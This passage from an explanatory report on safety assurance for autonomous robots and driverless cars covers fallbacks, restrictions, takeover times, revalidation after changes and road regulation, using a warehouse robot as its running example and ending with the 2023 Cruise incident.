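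Engineers can relax the requirement to prove in advance that the safety controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks while the system runs, though the checks themselves must be correct. They prove that the resulting architecture is safe and apply it to simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

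Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), allows a person to act as either the complex function or the recovery function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain a rule from the drafting of that edition. Every operating point needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation at that point. An evidence summary should therefore exclude any condition with no working fallback, however well the robot performs in it.

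### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping, the obvious fallback for many machines, can itself be dangerous. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, possibly onto the person beside it. If a car stops in a motorway lane, the drivers behind it have to avoid hitting it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 110 m to stop.

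Engineers therefore plan for a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that the system can reach when it cannot safely continue. The two-legged robot might crouch with both hands on a rail, and the car might stop on the hard shoulder. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for aeroplanes and a safe orbit for spacecraft. *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) says that a drone close to its landing site may be safest finishing its flight.

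An automatic response can also be worse than the fault it is meant to correct. *Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008) describes American Airlines Flight 903, whose pilots were recovering from a violent upset in 1997 when the display system measured a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. The reading was correct, and the reset left the pilots without the displays they needed to recover.

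Cutting all power to the warehouse robot would similarly be unsafe, because it holds cartons by suction and could drop a 10 kg carton on someone who has just opened the gate. The circuit should cut power to the motors and apply the brakes, but keep the vacuum pump running. The base also needs somewhere to stop that does not block a fire exit.

### Restrictions agreed in advance

After the immediate danger has passed, the operator has to decide how much work the robot may still do. From mildest to most severe, the restrictions could be:

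1. a lower speed or a greater distance from people;
2. fewer aisles, hours or types of carton;
3. no use of a skill that depends on a doubtful sensor;
4. continuous supervision by an attendant;
5. withdrawal of one robot;
6. grounding of every robot with the same configuration.

The right choice depends on how serious the doubt is and how widely it applies. A bent gripper affects one robot, whereas a software fault that stops the sensor from detecting people could affect the whole fleet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also cautions that a restricted mode needs its own explicit limits. For example, running the arm at half speed shortens its stopping distance but doesn't improve its suction grip on a glossy carton.

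Airlines settle many such questions before a fault occurs. An aircraft's *minimum equipment list* names the items that may be broken at takeoff, the conditions that then apply and how soon the airline must repair them. A broken position light, for instance, may limit the aircraft to daylight flights. The airline writes the list and the regulator approves it, so the captain does not have to negotiate over a broken part while the cabin is full and the departure slot is about to expire. A shift supervisor with lorries waiting at the loading door faces similar pressure.

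Such a list can fail when permitted faults combine. Rushby recounts how two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both computers controlling the fuel pumps had known faults, but together they met the minimum requirements for flight. The computer that the system rated healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. The backup did not take over, because it required both computers to report failure. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

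HORIBA MIRA's table of manoeuvres, conditions and necessary equipment would help with known combinations of faults. For other combinations, the warehouse can adopt the rule that if a second fault appears while the first is unresolved, the robot stops work until an engineer has considered them together.

### Can a person take over in time?

Many plans rely on a person as the fallback. The best evidence on whether this works comes from cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking.

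An earlier analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed for the average would leave some of them without enough time. In one experiment, the average for young, undistracted drivers also rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 in heavy traffic.

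Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over, but the review cites a study in which drivers given that long still had a poor understanding of the situation around them. A driver who has started to brake may not know what to do next. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that various studies recommended and found an average of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If the request comes very early, however, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

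Remote control adds a delay. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people driving a mobile robot remotely with six levels of delay. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The paper interprets the lower speed as a deliberate way to keep control, which is sensible but uses more of the available time. An operator also needs to know who is in control. McDermid and Parsons describe a vehicle that might disobey a remote driver's command to avoid a collision, while someone on site holds a third set of controls.

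People can therefore take over when the system warns them many seconds ahead and stays safe in the meantime, but the evidence does not support relying on them to prevent an imminent collision. The warehouse attendant may be 20 m away and would take 12.5 seconds to arrive, walking at 1.6 metres per second. That is soon enough to free a jammed carton but far too late to stop the arm. The operator should time the attendant on a busy shift before relying on them even to clear jams.

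### Who lets the robot resume?

Restricting a robot takes less knowledge than letting it resume. Rushby observes that a diagnosis needs to be only precise enough to choose the response. With a faulty jet engine, for example, the choices are to do nothing, reduce power, shut it down or discharge its fire extinguisher. Similarly, a slow braking test is enough reason to switch the warehouse robot off. Before switching it back on, someone has to know whether the cause was worn pads, oil on the disc or a faulty timer.

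*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows a robot to resume only once the problem is resolved and someone has renewed the robot's authority to act. For brief, well-understood problems, the renewal can be automatic. For example, Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. In other systems, the backup keeps control until a person has assessed the problem and reset the system.

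Automatic resumption can make a machine switch repeatedly between running and pausing. If the warehouse robot pauses whenever the camera image is too dark and resumes as soon as it is bright enough, a passing cloud could stop it dozens of times. The engineers could program the robot to wait for 30 seconds of steady brightness before resuming, and to call the supervisor after the third pause in an hour. Automatic retries also need a limit, because each failed grip may damage the carton or loosen it on the shelf.

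After an injury or near miss, staff should make the area safe and preserve the evidence before repairing anything. McDermid and Parsons recommend verifying that the autonomous functions are off and that nobody can switch them back on remotely by mistake. They also advise saving the software and data as they were, because a routine restart or update could erase evidence of the cause.

Anyone on site should be able to stop the robot, but fewer people should be able to restart it. The shift supervisor is responsible for the day's output, so will be tempted to lift a restriction early. If a restriction protects a condition the site director relied on when accepting the risk, such as the locked aisles, only the director should lift it, after hearing from the safety engineer. Regulators can also impose restrictions that no one at the site can lift.

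### Restrictions that people learn to ignore

A robot that keeps stopping may be too slow to be worth using, and staff may start to bypass its safeguards. Because of this danger, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

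The developers therefore measured what pilots would tolerate. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to recover. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

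The warehouse should copy the measurement but not the off switch, because an F-16 usually has an alert pilot who can avoid the ground without help, whereas nobody else will stop the robot's arm in time. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar distinction with lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening is acceptable if it keeps the doors from closing on someone. The operator can reduce needless stops with better sensors, or by slowing the robot earlier so that it rarely has to stop. The operator should not lower a gate switch's false-alarm rate by accepting more missed hazards, although that may be reasonable for a count of failed picks.

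Frequent restrictions can also be a sign that the claim is too broad. If low sun stops the robot in aisle 1 every morning, the supervisor will start to treat the alarm as routine. It would be better to exclude aisle 1 from the claim before nine o'clock and schedule people to work there, so that alarms are rare enough for someone to investigate.

### The warehouse robot's response lines

Like a minimum equipment list, the summary can state the responses before anyone needs them:

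| Lapse | Immediate response | Restriction | Condition for resuming | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gate opens while the arm has power | Motors off, brakes on, vacuum kept | Arm stays off | Aisle empty and every gate shut | Attendant |
| Braking test slow or missing | Arm stays off | People do the picking; vendor checks robots with the same brakes | Cause corrected and a new test under 0.45 seconds | Maintenance engineer |
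| Camera image outside its range | Pause before the next pick | Work in other aisles | 30 seconds of steady brightness | Automatic; shift supervisor after three pauses in an hour |
| A new type of carton arrives | Order goes to a person | People handle that type | Trials support adding it to the list | Site director, on the safety engineer's advice |
| An unacceptable violation | Robot goes to its minimal risk condition; staff isolate it and save the logs | Robot out of service; vendor considers grounding the fleet | Cause found, correction tested and assessor consulted | Site director |

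## Which changes require revalidation, and how much earlier evidence survives?

An open gate or a slow brake is visible, but a claim can also lapse without any accident or breakdown, as with the glossy cartons. Suppose the vendor updates the controller of the warehouse robot's arm overnight, and the robot makes 5,000 clean picks the next day. The claim lapsed when the vendor installed the update, because the evaluators had tested the old controller. The clean picks are useful evidence about the new controller, but the operator got them by running an untested configuration in service.

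*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists seven kinds of change that can have this effect. With a few additions, they fall into four groups:

| What changes | Warehouse examples |
|---|---|
| The system | A retrained model, new firmware, a replaced camera, a different gripper |
| The task or site | New shelves, a second building, temporary staff, another person who may order work |
| The surrounding world | A supplier's glossier cartons, a change to a cloud service, a new way to attack wireless networks |
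| What people know | A near miss, a hazard that someone discovers elsewhere, a new safety standard |

In the last group, the robot and the warehouse may be unchanged. For example, if another site finds that the same safety sensor misses people in dark clothing, the claim is in doubt here too. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, lists new laws, standards and best practices among the triggers for revising a safety argument, although it describes data that vehicles collect in service as the likely source of most revisions.

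Improvements also need revalidation. A new model might raise safe success from 98% to 99% but drop more cartons near people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore advises against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score is higher. It recommends particular care with robots that keep learning after deployment, since the new data may gradually weaken limits that evaluators had checked.

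### Should evidence expire?

A test result does not become false just because time passes, but small changes that escape notice are a reason to give it an expiry date. Over a year, half the pickers may leave, the floor may wear smooth and the shelves may sag without anyone recording it.

California uses both approaches for driverless vehicles. According to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Final Statement of Reasons*, testing permits last two years, and the two years restart for a driverless permit when the department approves a modification. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, permits for commercial deployment have no end date and stay valid until the department suspends or revokes them or the manufacturer gives them up.

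The evidence for the warehouse robot goes out of date in different ways, so a single expiry date for the whole summary would be too crude. The braking result already expires every day. Wear on the suction cups depends on use, so a limit of 100,000 picks, or 20 days' work, would make more sense than a date. The results of the trials with people walking in depend on how staff behave, which nobody measures continuously, so repeating those trials yearly is reasonable. A proof of the arm's stopping distance needs no expiry date, but it no longer applies once the load or the brakes differ from its assumptions.

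An expiry date should be a backstop for changes that the monitors miss. The date does harm if people treat the summary as guaranteed until then, or renew the summary just by changing the date. Renewal should require at least a small random sample of new trials.

### Tracing a change to its claims

When somebody proposes or discovers a change, engineers have to work out which parts of the summary it affects. This is called *impact analysis*, and it could go as follows:

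1. Describe the change in full, including its side effects. A replacement camera may come with new firmware, for example.
2. Follow it through the safety case to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence that depends on the changed item.
3. Sort these into still valid, no longer valid and uncertain.
4. Restrict any work that depends on the second and third groups.
5. Choose the new tests or analysis, and carry them out.
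6. Reissue the affected lines with the new configuration, date and evidence, and keep the old version on file.

The three categories in step 3 come from *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes attaching to each claim an estimate of the cost of replacing its evidence. Engineers could then plan the work by cost and importance to safety.

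In step 5, a minor change may need only *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check that the system still works. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests evaluating the system again when a change affects its body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour.

The analysis can miss an affected claim, but it can also mark too many claims as affected. A survey that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite found that existing impact analyses tend to be overly pessimistic, and that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and prone to error. Excessive caution is also risky, because an operator who had to run 3,000 new trials for every security patch would soon start putting off patches.

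### A patch, a gripper and a second building

Suppose the vendor issues a security patch because an attacker could send the robot orders over the wireless network. The patch leaves the motors, sensors and model alone, but it could slow the computer down. On walkways, the robot moves at no more than 0.4 metres per second and needs 1.6 m to stop for someone running towards it at 3 metres per second. It detects people at 3 m, so it has 1.4 m to spare, which allows

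1.4 ÷ (0.4 + 3) ≈ 0.4 seconds

of extra delay. The engineers measure the reaction time with the computer under heavy load and find that the worst case has risen by 0.02 seconds. They also replay the camera images from the trials to check that the patched robot issues the same commands as before. If the model chooses movements partly at random, they have to use the same random numbers in both runs.

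If the commands match, all 3,000 trials still count and only the software version in the summary changes. The claim would not hold without the patch, because the robot is supposed to take orders only from the order system and the shift supervisor.

A new gripper affects much more. Suppose it has larger suction cups for the glossy cartons and weighs 1 kg more than the old one. It changes how often the robot drops cartons, how well it holds them when a gate cuts the motors' power, and how quickly the arm stops. None of the 3,000 picks can count towards the new gripper's success or violation rate. But the distances at which the sensor detected people in the 150 entry trials remain valid as long as the gripper doesn't block the sensor's view, and the engineers can combine them with new braking tests. Without the separate branches of the safety case, they would have to repeat the entry trials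 too.

Suppose the same robot is used at a second site where the floor has a 3% slope. Going downhill, the base can brake at only about 1.7 metres per second squared instead of 2, which lengthens its stopping distance on walkways from 1.6 m to 1.7 m. That is still well within 3 m, so a short calculation and a few tests should be enough to confirm the stopping distance. The entry trials have to start again, because different people work there and the aisles have different blind corners.

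The picking results can carry over if the cartons, shelves and lighting are similar, but the engineers have to adjust them for the site's orders. The robot succeeded with 95% of heavy cartons and 98.3% of lighter ones. If 30% of orders at the second site are heavy, the expected rate is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 98.3% ≈ 97.3%

This estimate is above the 97% criterion, but its lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 96.5%, mainly because the trials included just 300 heavy cartons. The operator can run more trials with heavy cartons. Alternatively, people could move enough heavy cartons to keep them at 15% of the robot's picks, which would raise the lower bound to about 97.4%.

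### How much are the old trials worth?

The patch left all the trials valid and the gripper left none of the picks. Many changes are somewhere in between, such as retraining the carton-finding model on a few hundred new images. One way to deal with them is to count each old trial as a fraction, *w*, of a new one. If there were no violations before or after the change, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the violation rate of about

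3 ÷ (*w* × old trials + new trials)

With *w* = ½, the 3,000 old trials count as 1,500, so 1,500 new trials without a failure restore the earlier bound of 0.1%. Statisticians call this kind of weighting a *power prior*.

The arithmetic is easy, but nothing in it justifies the half. The last column below shows the risk if the change has in fact raised the violation rate to 0.1%:

| Weight of each old trial | New clean trials to restore the bound | Chance that the new trials miss the problem |
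|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 74% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 22% |
| 10% | 2,700 | 7% |
| 0% | 3,000 | 5% |

If the change mattered, the old trials provide no evidence about the new rate, and only the new trials can reveal the problem. Giving the old trials substantial weight is therefore justified only when there is good reason to believe the change was harmless.

Old results can also hide a decline. Suppose the retrained robot fails 42 of its 1,500 new picks, or 2.8%. The new picks alone give a lower bound of 96.4% for safe success, which does not meet the criterion. Adding the old record of 30 failures in 1,500 at half weight raises the bound to 97.1%, which does. The summary should report both figures, because otherwise the robot would pass based on results from a model it no longer runs.

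Engineers could justify the weight they give earlier evidence by running both versions on the same recorded images and physically testing the picks on which the versions disagree. Once the new version moves the arm differently, though, the later images no longer show what its camera would see. A history of harmless updates also helps, but even if 20 earlier updates caused no problems, as many as 14% of such updates could still cause one, at 95% confidence.

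*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) sets a stricter rule: tests support a reliability claim only if they used the software version the claim covers. For machine-learning components, data from earlier versions are probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what changed. Excluding those data is a sensible default for a retrained model unless a direct comparison of the versions gives good reason to use them.

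### Carrying confidence across a change

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful alternative to a fixed discount. It gives the least favourable result that fits the assessors' stated beliefs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply it to a driverless car that has operated safely in autumn and winter and must now operate in spring and summer. In their version, assessors also state how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

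In the numerical example, the assessors are 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confident that spring and summer are no worse than the old season. They want to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new season, their confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to about 89.9%. The 1,000 old scenarios provided as much evidence as about 120 new ones, so each counted for about 12% of a new scenario.

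That percentage does not hold in general. As the old record grows, each further scenario adds less, and the total is capped at a level that depends on the assessors' starting beliefs. The assessors also need a reason to think that the new conditions are no worse, which would be hard to argue for a warehouse with a sloping floor and more heavy cartons. In this form, the method covers only changes in conditions, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car's software for later work.

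Salako and Muhammad describe related methods for vehicles that do change. One combines the operating record from before the change with the assessors' prior confidence that the software has no faults. Another, "confidence bootstrapping", ties each stage of a deployment to a conservative prediction of how long the system will run without failing. Exposure stays low while confidence is low, and safe operation then supports a longer prediction. For example, a vendor with 200 warehouse robots could first install a retrained model on five of them, behind locked gates. Those five would make 25,000 picks a day, enough to reveal a violation rate of 0.1% within hours.

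### What the law counts as a change

Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new approval. California answers with a list. The rules that the state finalised on 28 April 2026 require a manufacturer to amend its deployment permit before it:

1. changes the level of automation;
2. adds a type of road;
3. raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
4. adds a geographic area;
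5. removes a restriction on operating conditions;
6. adds a make or model of vehicle;
7. changes the permitted days or hours.

The manufacturer has to submit an updated safety case and pay $3,275, and may not deploy the change until the department approves it. It also has to complete at least 25,000 new test miles for most vehicles, compared with 50,000 for the original application, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, compared with a million. In effect, the earlier evidence reduces the required mileage by a fixed amount for each vehicle class, whether the manufacturer wants to add Sundays or motorways. The law firm Covington warns that manufacturers may have to allow for the approval time when they plan changes.

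New driving software is not on the list, so a manufacturer can replace the model that steers the car without amending the permit if none of the seven items changes. The department can still suspend the permit. A manufacturer can also raise the top speed from 35 to 50 miles per hour without an amendment, which roughly doubles the braking distance. The list is easy to apply, but it mostly covers where, when and how fast a vehicle drives.

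The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure in which the maker of a medical device with AI describes future software changes in a *predetermined change control plan* before making them. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione reported in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that, under an earlier version, the plan should describe the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and the likely impact of the modifications. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the maker can then make each covered change without a new marketing application. Changes outside the plan may still require one.

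The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification* to a high-risk AI system. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and in many cases the provider carries it out. The Act defines a substantial modification in general terms, as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

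These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case, so the 2028 date may not apply to the warehouse robot.

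Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified the grace period for existing systems. Under the 2024 text, most systems already in use come under the high-risk rules only after a significant change in their design, which gives providers a reason to delay improvements.

| Rule | What a developer can do without new approval |
|---|---|
| California's seven changes | Update the driving software within the limits of the permit |
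| FDA change control plan | Make the changes in the authorised plan, using its methods |
| EU substantial modification | Make changes that were planned in the initial assessment, or that affect neither compliance nor purpose |

The FDA's approach fits best for a robot with frequent software updates, because the developer has to commit to the tests before seeing the results. Unforeseen changes fall outside that approach but within the EU definition, which requires the provider to judge whether a change affects compliance. The provider has a motive to conclude that it doesn't.

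### Safety cases that update with the system

Much of impact analysis is bookkeeping, and researchers have tried to automate it. They often refer to *assurance cases*, which have the same structure as safety cases but can also cover other properties, such as security.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for software that changes its own settings, and applies it to an underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system. The vehicle measures the ocean with several sensors, and must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 m while its sensors use no more than 120 joules. If a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new speed and combination of sensors, checks them against a mathematical model, and adds the result to the assurance case. If it finds no suitable settings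 within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

All of this happens without human involvement, but only for changes that engineers have already modelled. ENTRUST could justify switching to a spare sensor included in those models, but not fitting a new type of sensor. Engineers also write the first part of the case before deployment, and the method assumes that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct.

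*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) covers changes that engineers make. Its prototype tool links each part of an assurance case to the designs, analyses and models it relies on. When engineers change one of these, the tool can identify the affected claims and run a separate program to recheck mathematical proofs. Wei and colleagues demonstrated the tool on another underwater vehicle. They acknowledge that someone still has to show that the models match the real machine.

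Abeywickrama and colleagues' November 2025 framework is meant to cover design, operation and later changes. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. It slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one. When an engineer saves a changed list of the properties to check, a plug-in reruns the probability calculations and rewrites that part of the assurance case.

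Only the design stage has been built so far. Engineers still link the results of a second checking tool by hand, as well as inserting the labels that would connect claims to monitors and future changes. The automated impact analysis, which would help most with a new gripper, remains future work. If someone fitted a battery that drained faster, a person would have to notice and enter the new figure into the model before any recalculation could be useful.

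### The warehouse robot's change lines

For now, the warehouse needs people to do the analysis, but it can borrow the FDA's idea and agree in advance on how to handle the likeliest changes:

| Change | Who approves it | New evidence before normal use | Earlier evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Site safety engineer, under the agreed plan | Reaction time, replayed images, braking test | All, if the commands match |
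| Retrained carton-finding model | Site director | Comparison with the old model, then 3,000 picks behind locked gates | No picks, unless the assessor accepts a written case for a discount |
| New gripper | Site director | 3,000 picks, braking tests, holding a carton after a power cut | Detection of people |
| Second building | Director of that site | Site survey, gate tests, entry trials, braking on the slope | Picks, adjusted for that site's orders |
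| No known change for a year | Site safety engineer | Random sample of picks, entry trials with current staff | All, unless the new results differ |

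## What do road regulators require, and what happened when driverless cars failed on freeways?

Roads provide the fullest public test of whether bounded claims, monitoring and restrictions work in practice. A warehouse operator can keep its trials and near misses private, but a driverless taxi operator needs a permit and works where anyone with a phone can record its cars. Those cars also share the road with people who never agreed to take part. Regulators publish their rules and, at least sometimes, their reasons for withdrawing a permission. The largest fleets drive far enough for analysts to count crashes.

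### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt. The two have the same technical requirements but different legal force. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD), including those that may ask a driver to take over. They do not cover driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

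Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* and other summaries describe four main duties for the manufacturer:

- run a *safety management system*, meaning the company's processes for managing safety from development through to service, and let auditors examine it;
- write a safety case for the claim that the system is free from unreasonable risk;
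- describe the ODD and show that the tests cover it;
- monitor the vehicles in service and report serious events to the authorities.

The vehicle also has to carry a recorder for safety data, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the texts said the texts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A fixed test is easy to enforce, but a manufacturer can tune a car to pass it, and no short list of tests covers everything the car will encounter. A safety case can cover much more, provided someone competent reads it critically.

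According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Regulation No. 185 requires the manufacturer to explain how its chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and to state its methods, metrics and targets. Assessors then check whether the simulations, track tests and road tests together provide enough evidence for the safety case. The evidence must also cover foreseeable conditions in the area of operation, including some outside the ODD. A manufacturer whose cars will foreseeably encounter roadworks therefore cannot avoid testing them just by excluding them from the ODD.

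Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, summarizes this by saying that miles driven are not evidence. That goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which list road testing as one of the three sources of evidence. Under those paragraphs, however, a large total mileage is not enough unless the manufacturer shows which conditions it included.

### Whom the rules bind, and when

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. In countries that apply it, manufacturers will need an authority's approval, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's blog post, describes GTRs as non-binding templates.

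According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, each party to the 1998 agreement should then begin the process of bringing some or all of a GTR into its national rules, or explain in writing why it cannot. The GTR therefore binds no manufacturer until a government has brought it into national rules.

Regulation No. 185 was not in force in early December 2026 either. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties to the 1958 agreement have six months to object. The regulation is considered adopted and enters into force only if no more than one-fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

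The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists work zones as a possible chapter of the updated guidance, but the comment period runs until July 2027. For now, an American driverless taxi company answers mainly to the states where it operates, and to NHTSA over defects and recalls.

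### How the rules compare with the five statements

The UN rules require most of the content of the five statements, but let the manufacturer decide what some of it means. The clearest example is the requirement that the system be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected that the draft gave no way to measure this, and quoted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards do not yet exist.

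The Alliance's point about measurement is sound, although it has an interest in lighter rules and also opposed any review of safety cases before deployment. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, and would not presume that any one approach is better. The manufacturer would then choose the comparison, and the authority would judge that choice. The authority should ask whether the manufacturer set its threshold before seeing the results.

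The first versions of the UN texts also contain no common taxonomy for describing the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of unfinished work, so two manufacturers could describe the same road in different terms. The Alliance considers ISO 34503 sufficient and argues that manufacturers have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition requires more testing. But the incentive to reduce testing can also lead a manufacturer to leave out difficult conditions that its cars will meet anyway.

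Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, describes in-service monitoring as closely linked to the safety case. The Alliance complained that the reporting thresholds were too broad, because a person who fetched a bandage from a pharmacy might count as needing medical attention, and a minor sensor fault could leave a car in need of a tow. A broader category is worth some extra paperwork on trivial incidents, since thresholds based only on injury and damage would miss a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody. The Alliance also said it was unclear how manufacturers should handle changes to the ODD after certification, and asked that small adjustments not require full recertification.

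Assessors may also struggle with the text of Regulation No. 185. A UK paper of 30 September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, found requirements with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex for performance tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. The regulation provides for a safety management system, criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results, and reports from use on the road. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to this framework soon after its adoption.

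China's counterpart is GB 44721:2026, a national standard. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. The rules should therefore cover much the same parts of the summary as the GTR.

California's rules, which the state finalised in April 2026, put more weight on the individual permit:

| Statement | UN texts | EU 2022/1426 | California |
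|---|---|---|---|
| Configured system | System description in the safety case | Information document for the vehicle type | Make, model and level of automation; new driving software alone needs no amendment |
| Tasks and conditions | ODD, but no common taxonomy | Relevant traffic scenarios, with criteria tied to the ODD | Approved areas, road types, speed, days and hours |
| Criteria met | Level of a competent and careful driver; manufacturer proposes coverage targets | No unreasonable risk | Minimum test mileage, plus the safety case |
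| Evidence and assumptions | Safety case; simulation, track and road tests | Manufacturer's documents and validation results | Structured safety case |
| Restriction or revalidation | Monitoring and reports; handling of ODD changes unclear in the draft | Reports from use | Seven listed changes; department can restrict or suspend |

The bottom row is the weakest. All three systems provide for reports or intervention, but they largely leave manufacturers to connect each reading to a specific claim. A regulator may therefore learn of an incident without learning which part of the safety case it contradicts. The rules also focus on the full safety case, so the short statement that a decision-maker could read in ten minutes is optional.

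### California's mileage and its power to restrict

In California, a manufacturer moves from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then to commercial deployment. At each testing stage, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires at least 50,000 test miles for light-duty vehicles and 500,000 for heavy-duty ones. An application to deploy must also include a structured safety case.

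Fifty thousand miles is very little evidence about injuries. By the rule of three, a car that drove that far without injuring anyone could still injure someone as often as once every 17,000 miles or so, a distance that many people drive in a year or two. The mileage is even weaker evidence about rare conditions. If a car met an active construction closure once every 1,000 miles, it would meet about 50 in one stage of testing. Even if it handled all of them correctly, it might still fail at up to 6% of closures.

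The mileage requirement exposes the car to ordinary traffic that nobody designed as a test. The UN approach of checking coverage is better at finding conditions the car didn't encounter in those miles, so a regulator could reasonably ask for both.

More important for cars already in service, the DMV can now limit a permit by fleet size, location, speed or weather. If part of a claim no longer holds, the DMV can restrict only the operation which that part covered.

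On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying still was the only safe response with a person under the car, although pulling over is often a good way to reach a minimal risk condition.

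On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, though the company could still test with safety drivers. The department found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging.

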